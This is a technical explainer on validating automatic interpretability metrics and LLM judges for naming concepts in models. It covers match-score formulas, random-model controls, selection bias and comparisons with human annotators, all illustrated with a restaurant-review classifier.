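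| Accuracy | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Intersection over union is the number of reviews that the name describes and the concept fires on, divided by the number that meet at least one of these two conditions. It always ranks names in the same order as F1.

Balanced accuracy hardly falls for the broad name, because the 200 wrong reviews again disappear among the 9,800 non-firing ones. For a concept that fires on a share f of the texts, doubling the reach of a perfect name costs only

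f / (2(1 − f))

which is 0.01 for this concept and 0.0005 for one that fires on a thousandth of the texts. A builder who ranks names by balanced accuracy will therefore tend to accept "Complains about service" where "Complains about slow service" is right.

A formula passed if the score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons and other units. Five of the 18 passed: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines both kinds of share in the table's first two rows over all possible thresholds. Oikarinen and colleagues prefer correlation to cosine similarity because adding a constant to all of a concept's scores can distort the cosine without changing which texts score highest. Correlation was also the best at picking the right names for units whose meaning they already knew.

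Some popular scores favour narrow names instead, including the pairwise comparison behind FADE's clarity and responsiveness. If a concept covers all slow service, texts about slow drinks will score higher than the other text in nearly every pair, so "slow drinks" will look like an excellent name even though it covers only part of the concept.

A good formula can still fail if the inputs are poorly chosen. Correlation passed both tests when the researchers drew the inputs at random, but failed the extra labels test when half of the sample came from the inputs with the strongest activations. For a concept present in 1% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs the name covers lowered the score by 0.15 in the random sample but by only 0.003 in the other. Published simulation scores often come from samples of this second kind.

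A broader name usually adds related things, as "animal" adds cats and horses to "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra labels test on images, replacing the random additions with the next broader category from a dictionary of word meanings. They call the results essentially identical, and the same formulas passed both versions. But balanced accuracy fell for 65% of the neurons with real categories and for none with random additions, so the random version can make balanced accuracy look worse than it is.

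A builder can do the same by hand, scoring "Complains about service" and "Complains about slow drinks" alongside "Complains about slow service". If all three get the same score, the formula may be flawed, or the test may contain too few reviews about rude waiters and late main courses. If the broader name scores higher on a formula that passes both tests, it may be the better name.

### Scoring concepts from an untrained model

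A match score can depend entirely on the name and still give no information about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their learned weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and randomised models. Llama 3.1 70B then named 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the names by fuzzing and detection.

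Trained and randomised models scored similarly in many settings, particularly when the models were larger. Among the smallest models, the randomised ones scored further below the trained ones. The researchers also fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, with different noise each time the same word appeared. Scores then fell almost to the level of guessing, which shows that the test does not guarantee high scores.

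A possible explanation for this result is that a random network, though it can't understand a text, processes the word "papers" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on it. The name "the word 'papers'" is easy to write and predicts the feature very well. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models fired on more. In randomised models, names were also less accurate for features that fired on more tokens. Only the trained models had a clear group of features that fired on many different words and still had accurate names.

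So the names from the random models weren't wrong, and shuffling them would presumably have lowered their scores. But a high average score isn't evidence that training produced meaningful concepts. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with parts held at or near random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Some scores do pass this kind of control. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which used annotated images, a measure called TAPAScore dropped nearly to zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations.

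### Choosing the best of several names

A language model can easily write ten names for a concept, and the builder will naturally keep the one with the highest match score. That score is then too high, even if the test has none of the faults above. Suppose all ten names are equally good and each would match the concept on 70% of texts in the long run. On a sample of 50 texts, chance moves each result by about

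√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. If the ten names make their mistakes independently, the best result will average about 80%. The winner is no better than the others, and on new texts it will go back to 70%. With 500 texts the best result would average about 73%, and with only two names and 50 texts about 74%. Names that resemble each other make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect.

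The remedy is to write the names from one batch of texts, choose between them using a second, and measure the chosen name on an unused third. Keeping the batches separate takes some care. Chen found that delphi uses the same random seed to draw the examples for writing a name and the examples for testing it, so the model that writes the name sees ten of the 50 test examples.

Scoring the winning name on fresh texts corrects its score but doesn't improve the choice of name. Chen had Jev score 105 published names for 49 features. The best name on Neuronpedia's snippets was also the best on natural windows for 36 features. The two kinds of text disagreed for the other 13, or 27%, which is about how often two halves of the same set disagreed (25% to 31%). About ten natural windows per feature were too few to pick a winner. In such cases the builder might as well choose the name that people find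 clearest.

The same thing happens when a builder keeps only the concepts with the best scores. van der Ben and colleagues found that average scores were fairly steady from one random draw of example texts to the next, but individual features' scores varied a great deal. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. A list of the ten best concepts from one draw would therefore mostly reflect luck in the choice of examples.

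### Which controls work on whole documents

Most of this evidence comes from features that activate on single tokens rather than from concepts with one score per review. Tests that swap in a different, broader or narrower name work just as well on whole reviews. Oikarinen and colleagues included concept bottleneck models among their test cases, and their formulas need only one score per text. Testing on fresh texts may matter even more for whole documents, because they take longer to judge and samples tend to be small.

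Rules about marked tokens no longer apply, since a whole review has no marks, but the builder can check other clues, namely the review's length, star rating, source website and position in the file. If 80% of the firing reviews have more than 100 words, compared with 30% of the others, length alone gives a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Shuffling the reviews removes position as a clue. The builder can also choose non-firing reviews with the same mix of lengths and star ratings as the firing ones, then scale the results back up to the whole collection.

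A low star rating is a real clue to slow service, because slow service makes diners unhappy. A rule based on star ratings can therefore score well even when "slow service" is the right name. In that case the test can't distinguish "slow service" from "unhappy diners", but comparing reviews with the same rating will.

The control with an untrained model makes sense only if the concepts are learned features. The builder can randomise the network, find and name concepts in the same way, and compare their match scores with those of the original concepts. Heap and colleagues studied features that activate on individual tokens, so it is unclear whether a random network would do as well when each concept gets one score for a whole review. Features that respond to a single word may be less useful for long reviews, but a concept such as "mentions pizza" could still work.

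The restaurant classifier has no learned features to randomise, but swapping the question given to the scorer is still useful. The builder can ask about the menu and the parking in reviews that mention neither. Both scores should be 0, so if happy reviews get +1 on both questions and angry ones get −1, the diner's mood is affecting the scores.

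## Testing which automatic scores track human judgment

Detection, simulation and similar scores are automatic proxies for human judgments. Swapping in a wrong name shows whether a score depends on the name, but only a comparison with human judgments can show whether people find the highest-scoring names the clearest or most accurate.

### How to validate an automatic proxy

The builder of an automatic score must first decide which human judgment it should replace. People can rate how well they understand the concept name "Menu Variety", how narrow it is, or how well it fits a set of reviews. A score that predicts one of these ratings may not predict another.

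The next step is to find out how repeatable the score and the human ratings are. The builder calculates the score twice for the same concepts and has at least two people rate them. If two runs of the score correlate at r₁, and two people's ratings correlate at r₂, then the score and one person's ratings can be expected to correlate at no more than

√(r₁r₂)

The fuzzing scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested had a stability of 0.24 for one model. Even if human ratings were perfectly repeatable, those scores could correlate with them at no more than about √0.24 ≈ 0.49.

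The builder then correlates the score with the ratings across many concepts, which should resemble those the proxy will be used to judge. Adding a few dozen meaningless concepts would raise the correlation, because almost any score separates them from "Slow Service", but it wouldn't help anyone choose between "Slow Service" and "Long Wait".

Finally, the builder compares the result with how well one person's ratings predict other people's. Suppose that all raters are equally reliable and that any two of them correlate at r. One person's ratings then correlate with the average of m others at

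r√m / √(1 + (m − 1)r)

while a proxy that captured everything the raters have in common would reach

√(mr) / √(1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.5 and three other raters, the figure for one person is 0.61 and the maximum is 0.87. A proxy that scores 0.70 would therefore be better than asking one more person, but would still miss some of what people agree on. Researchers often treat the figure for one person as a human ceiling, although a good proxy can exceed it.

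### Kendall's tau

Many of these studies measure correlation with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then for n concepts

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose people rank four names from clearest to least clear as "Slow Service", "Menu Variety", "Good Value" and "Temporal Service Aspects", and an automatic score gives the same ranking but with the middle two swapped. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

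Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0 means 50%, the share expected from guessing, and a tau of 0.6 means 80%. Tau is usually lower than the more familiar correlations for the same data, so it shouldn't be compared directly with them.

### The alternative annotator test

A correlation doesn't say whether a language model is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. The items can be reviews, if the question is whether a name applies, or names, if the question is how clear they are. The test works as follows:

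1. Set one person aside, say Anna.
2. For each item, calculate how well Anna's answer matches those of the remaining people, and how well the model's answer does. For yes-or-no questions, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer.
3. Count the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as Anna, and the share on which Anna matches at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
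4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than Anna's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues use an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. Suppose the model does at least as well as Anna on 92 of 100 reviews, and she does at least as well as the model on 90. With an ε of 0.1, the model clearly beats her, but without that allowance the difference could easily be chance.

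The model's advantage probability is its average share over all the people, which is the chance that its answer is at least as good as a randomly chosen person's. Because ties count for both sides, 0.5 isn't necessarily the break-even point. In the example, both Anna and the model are above 0.9.

One of the ten datasets in the study closely resembles the scoring in a restaurant classifier. Ten crowd workers judged what reviews said about four aspects of a restaurant, and GPT-4o beat nine of the ten workers, with an advantage probability of 0.93. When models rated summaries of texts, none passed overall without examples in the prompt, but most passed when the researchers tested coherence and relevance separately. A model may likewise judge "Cold Food" well but "Good Value" badly, so passing on a whole list of names doesn't guarantee passing on each one.

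The test requires the same people to judge every item, which crowd workers rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their program draws three human answers for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three with the model's answer and calculates alpha again, repeating the whole process on many random samples of the items. With three answers per item, the model passes if alpha doesn't fall by more than

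0.1 × (1 − α)

with reasonable statistical certainty. If people's alpha is 0.72, for example, it may fall by 0.028.

On the same collection of restaurant reviews, human alpha was 0.72, and all eleven models passed, raising it to between 0.77 and 0.79. Across all the datasets, which also included images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 when each could use its best prompt. No model passed on a dataset about persuasion, where replacing one person with even the best model lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.18.

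Omar and colleagues could check the test's results on one set of photographs with known right answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the test works badly when people hardly agree, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In simulations, random answers began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. A name like "Emotive rhetoric", with an alpha of about zero, needs a better definition before anyone looks for a model to apply it.

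### Which scores use the name?

The oldest automatic scores come from topic modelling and look only at a concept's most typical words. Normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, measures whether two words occur together more often than chance would predict:

NPMI(v, w) = log[P(v, w) / (P(v)P(w))] / −log P(v, w)

Here P(v) is the share of texts that contain the word v, and P(v, w) is the share that contain both v and w. NPMI is 1 if the words always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated, and close to −1 if they almost never occur together. If "waiter" appears in 10% of reviews, "slow" in 4% and both in 2%, then NPMI is log 5 / log 50 = 0.41. A concept's score is the average over all pairs of its top words.

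Embedding similarity replaces these counts with the cosine between the words' vectors, so it can score related words highly even if they rarely appear in the same text. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature that responds to "north", "west", "east" and "south". Embedding similarity ranked it first among 200 concepts. UCI, a co-occurrence score similar to NPMI, ranked it 172nd, because a passage often mentions only one direction.

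| Score | What goes into it | Does it use the name? |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI and similar counts | The concept's top words and a collection of texts | No |
| Embedding similarity | The concept's top words | No |
| Simulation | The name, some texts and the concept's actual values | Yes |
| LLM judge | Whatever the prompt contains | Sometimes |

The first two scores would stay the same if someone renamed the compass feature "Parking", so they can help a builder decide whether a concept is coherent enough to name, but not what to name it. A simulation score does use the name, though Chen showed that a rule that ignores the name can also score well. Some LLM judges are given only the texts on which a concept fires, not its name, so one has to check the prompt.

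### Two hundred word lists

Li and colleagues compared several automatic scores with human ratings of readability, or how easily people can understand a concept. The concepts were 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Three people saw two lists for each concept, one of words linked to its activation and one of words the model is most likely to produce when the concept is strongly active. They had up to five minutes per concept and rated the readability of each list from 1 to 5. Words could belong together because of their subject, grammar or form, such as a shared ending. The raters didn't know which method had produced a concept, and they never saw a name for it.

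The raters agreed well with each other. Tau between pairs of raters was 0.74 to 0.81 for the activating words and 0.72 to 0.77 for the output words, or 0.73 to 0.79 when the researchers averaged the two. The two best automatic scores for the activating words were nearly tied:

| Score | Kendall's tau | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Simulation | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

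Pearson's correlation depends on the size of the differences between scores, while Spearman's uses only ranks. Simulation does best on Pearson and embedding similarity does best on the other two measures, so which score ranks first depends on the measure. With 200 concepts, a Pearson correlation near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the gap between the scores' correlations.

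Both taus are well below the raters' average of 0.77 with each other. Ignoring ties, two raters put about 88% of concept pairs in the same order, while either automatic score matched people on about 78%. But ties make the comparison of taus somewhat unfair to the automatic scores. The raters mostly gave grades from 2 to 4. If a rater uses three grades equally often, a score without ties can reach a tau of at most 0.82, even if it never puts two concepts in the wrong order and the usual correction for ties is applied, whereas two raters who give identical grades get a tau of 1.

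Li and colleagues rejected the simulation score as not repeatable enough, because two runs on the same concepts correlated below their threshold of 0.9. In each run, GPT-4 writes a description of the concept before simulating from it, so some of the variation may come from changes in the description. Testing a fixed name would avoid that source of variation.

Embedding similarity is a fixed calculation, so it always gives the same result on the same texts. It also stayed consistent across ten different batches of texts, a more demanding test that the two co-occurrence scores in the study failed. Simulation was also expensive, at about a dollar per concept.

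The results for the output words show how narrow a validation can be. Simulation had a tau of only 0.09 with those ratings, which makes sense, because it predicts where a concept fires and not what the model writes afterwards. Embedding similarity between the output words had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the ratings, compared with 0.12 for simulation. (The 0.80 shouldn't be set against the raters' taus, since embedding similarity for the activating words had a Spearman of 0.70 but a tau of only 0.56.)

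The study gives embedding similarity one advantage, because the raters judged the same kind of word list that this score uses, whereas simulation depends on a description they never saw. Li and colleagues recommend embedding similarity as a cheap substitute for human raters in large evaluations. The evidence supports using it to separate coherent word lists from incoherent ones, but doesn't show that either score can be used to separate good names from bad ones. The automatic scores also exaggerated the difference between neurons and sparse autoencoder features, which people rated more alike.

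### Standing in for one annotator

Hoyle and colleagues tested automatic scores against a more practical judgment. Annotators named groups of documents and then applied those names to further documents. For each group, the researchers calculated tau between the annotators' answers and the topic model's own scores for seven documents. A high tau means that the model's scores track what people see in the group. Hoyle and colleagues then tested whether automatic scores ranked the groups in the same order as tau did, using 24 groups of Wikipedia articles and 24 groups of bills from the US Congress.

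They compared NPMI with language models that did the annotators' task, including writing a name. The table gives tau between each automatic ranking of the groups and the human ranking. The last row shows how well one person's results predicted those of the others.

| Score | Wikipedia, rating fit | Wikipedia, ordering documents | Bills, rating fit | Bills, ordering documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
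| NPMI | −0.15 | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | −0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| One person | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

NPMI, the score researchers most often use to compare topic models, had no useful relation to the human results. Part of the reason is that NPMI measures the coherence of a group's word list, which can be perfect even when the model assigns the wrong documents to the group. This study therefore doesn't show that NPMI is bad at judging word lists, but a builder needs to know whether the documents belong in the group.

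The larger language models did about as well as one person. That is a weak standard for the bills, where one person's results barely predicted the others'. With only 24 groups, most of the differences between these models could also be due to chance.

Language models did better on single documents. In the alternative annotator test for rating fit, four of the six models passed on Wikipedia articles and five on bills. When the researchers treated each group as one item, no model passed on Wikipedia with the same statistical test, though five still did on bills. That test isn't well suited to 24 items, and three models passed on Wikipedia with a test better suited to small samples. All these results are less direct because each annotator saw only one group, so the researchers had to combine answers from different people into artificial annotators.

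A model can be good at judging documents and worse at ranking groups because its mistakes within a group are related. If it names a baseball group too narrowly, it will rate several of the seven documents too low. Hoyle and colleagues suspect that language models wrote overly specific names for some Wikipedia groups because they had more information about the subject than the annotators did. Tau is also very sensitive to small changes when there are seven documents. Reversing one pair of neighbours changes it by 0.095. For one group, the model's ratings were almost the same as people's, but tau between them was only 0.48.

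### Validations from 2026

More recent studies have tested stronger judges, mostly on features of language models. The judges did well on the tasks closest to applying a concept name. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes a judge that decides whether a text shows a particular effect of changing a feature. One person checked 191 texts using the judge's description of each effect, without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with that person on 92% of them, and a second person agreed with the first on 93%. The judge found 98% of the effects the person found, but about 10% of the effects it reported were false alarms.

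High agreement on individual answers doesn't guarantee similar scores for whole features. In *C²R* (2026), a study of how to train sparse autoencoders, three people did the same task as GPT-5 mini. They described 30 features and made 450 predictions each about where the features would fire. Their answers matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the resulting feature scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.74. Most predictions were probably easy, so the few that differed had a large effect on which features scored higher. If the correlation rests on 30 pairs of scores, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

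In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-4o rate 100 features from 1 to 5 on how clearly the texts that most strongly activated each feature shared a pattern. GPT-4o gave the same rating as people for 91 features and was within one point for 98.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that gave every feature a 4 would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5. In the main experiment, the researchers' method had an average rating of 4.44, so at least 72% of its features must have got a 4 or 5. The 91% is harder to achieve by chance, but it is hard to judge without a rank correlation or a figure for agreement between people. GPT-4o also wrote its own description of each feature, so the rating measures whether the texts have something in common and doesn't test an existing name.

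In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings of written explanations with those of two researchers who knew the field. Each explanation described how the texts that activate a feature relate to the words that the feature makes a language model more likely to produce. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the explanations from 1 to 5, and the researchers rated 40 of them without seeing its ratings. Its ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those of the two researchers, not far below the 0.87 between the researchers.

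The sample was chosen to include features that the judge had rated low, medium and high, which tends to raise correlations. When a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated explanations for the full set of 250 features, its ratings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.65 with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had given most features in that set a 4, so there was little variation to rank. An automatic agent had also revised the explanations for up to ten rounds using DeepSeek's ratings as feedback, so some may have scored well because they suited this particular judge.

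Automatic judges tend to do worse on tasks that people also find hard. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) studies explanations of circuits, the parts of a network that work together on a task. Kappa between judges and people was 0.86 for whether an explanation identified the task correctly, 0.75 for the quality of the description, and 0.48 for whether the plan for testing the explanation was sound. People also agreed less with each other about the testing plan.

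The weakest result comes from *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), in which the model Qwen3 235B acted as a judge and had to select good features from 723 candidates. Three psychologists examined the same candidates and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| | Psychologists kept it | Psychologists rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Model kept it | 103 | 183 |
| Model rejected it | 35 | 402 |

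The paper emphasises that the model found 75% of the features that the psychologists kept. But the psychologists judged only 36% of the features that the model kept to be valid, and kappa works out to 0.31. Such a model can still save time. Reviewing only the 286 features that it kept would have cut the psychologists' work by 60%, though they would have missed 35 of the 138 valid features.

### Why the results differ

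| Study | Proxy | What people judged | Proxy compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Embedding similarity | Word lists for 200 concepts | τ = 0.56 | τ = 0.77 |
| Li and colleagues | Simulation | The same word lists | τ = 0.54 | τ = 0.77 |
| Hoyle and colleagues | NPMI | Fit of documents to 24 Wikipedia groups | τ = −0.15 | τ = 0.41 |
| Hoyle and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | The same documents | τ = 0.48 | τ = 0.41 |
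| *Many Are My Names* | LLM judge | Whether 191 texts show an effect | 92% agreement | 93% agreement |
| *C²R* | GPT-5 mini | Where 30 features fire | Pearson 0.74 | – |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4o | Patterns in texts for 100 features | 91% identical | – |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Explanations of 40 features | Spearman 0.81 and 0.78 | Spearman 0.87 |
| *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* | Qwen3 235B | Whether 723 features are valid | κ = 0.31 | – |

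The rows don't form a ranking, because people judged different things. Embedding similarity predicted ratings of word lists fairly well, while NPMI failed to predict how well a model's scores matched people's reading of documents. None of these studies tested embedding similarity on the second task, and it might fail there too. The two findings partly agree about co-occurrence counts, since Li and colleagues also discarded theirs as unreliable.

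The choice of concepts also affects the results. Li and colleagues combined neurons, many of which respond to nothing recognisable, with sparse autoencoder features, some of which are very clear. Concepts that vary this widely are easier to rank correctly than 24 topics of similar quality.

The human results also differ in precision. Li and colleagues had every rater judge all 200 concepts, so the ranking couldn't be distorted by some raters being more generous than others. Hoyle and colleagues had different people judge different groups, with only seven documents for each group. No proxy can predict the random part of such results, which helps explain why even one person reached only 0.41 on Wikipedia and 0.09 on bills.

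Some of the figures come from single answers and others from whole concepts. A builder who wants to know which reviews "Slow Service" applies to needs the single-answer figures, while one choosing the best 50 names from a list of 500 needs the whole-concept figures. The two can differ widely, as the 97.3% and 0.74 in *C²R* show.

None of these studies had ordinary readers rate how well they understood a concept name on its own. A builder who wants an LLM judge to predict clarity ratings for names like "Menu Variety" would have to collect some ratings from readers and compare the judge's scores with them. A list of 30 names is too short for the alternative annotator test, but the builder can combine names from several lists.

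### One proxy for several people

Even a proxy that passes every test may hide the fact that people disagree. Calderon and colleagues proved that the best possible judge in their test always gives the majority's answer or, for numerical ratings, the average. Suppose 60% of diners take "Good Value" to mean cheap, and 40% take it to mean worth the price. For an expensive restaurant that was worth the money, 60% will say that the name doesn't apply. Two diners chosen at random agree with each other

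0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

or 52% of the time. A model that always says no agrees with a random diner 60% of the time, so it looks like a better annotator than a person.

The disputed reviews may not count. With three annotators and yes-or-no answers, setting one annotator aside leaves two. If those two disagree, any answer the model gives matches exactly one of them, so the review is a tie. The model can therefore pass without being tested on the reviews that would reveal a badly worded name.

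Hoyle and colleagues name as a main limitation that their language-model annotators don't capture disagreement among people, which is a strong sign of a poor topic. They ran each model five times and averaged the answers, which smooths out variation. Looking at the five runs separately wouldn't solve the problem, because differences between runs of one model may not resemble differences between people.

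People's backgrounds can also lead them to different but reasonable readings. *Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues) describes a topic whose top words include "logic", "quantum", "formal" and "automata". Someone who knows formal semantics may name it differently from someone who knows quantum physics. The paper criticises coherence scores for assuming one neutral reading, and argues that different names don't make a topic less interpretable. Such differences do matter for a concept list, though, because everyone gets the same name. "Number of covers" is clear to a restaurant manager, who uses "cover" for a customer served, but may make a diner think of tablecloths, so a single clarity score can't be right for both.

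Omar and colleagues suggest two changes to their test for cases like these. The first is to fail a model that raises agreement too much, as well as one that lowers it. On the restaurant reviews, all eleven models passed the ordinary test but would presumably fail this one, because each raised alpha by at least 0.05 and the allowance was 0.028. The second change is to test the model separately against each group of people. A builder who expects managers and diners to read a name differently would then need at least three of each to judge every review.
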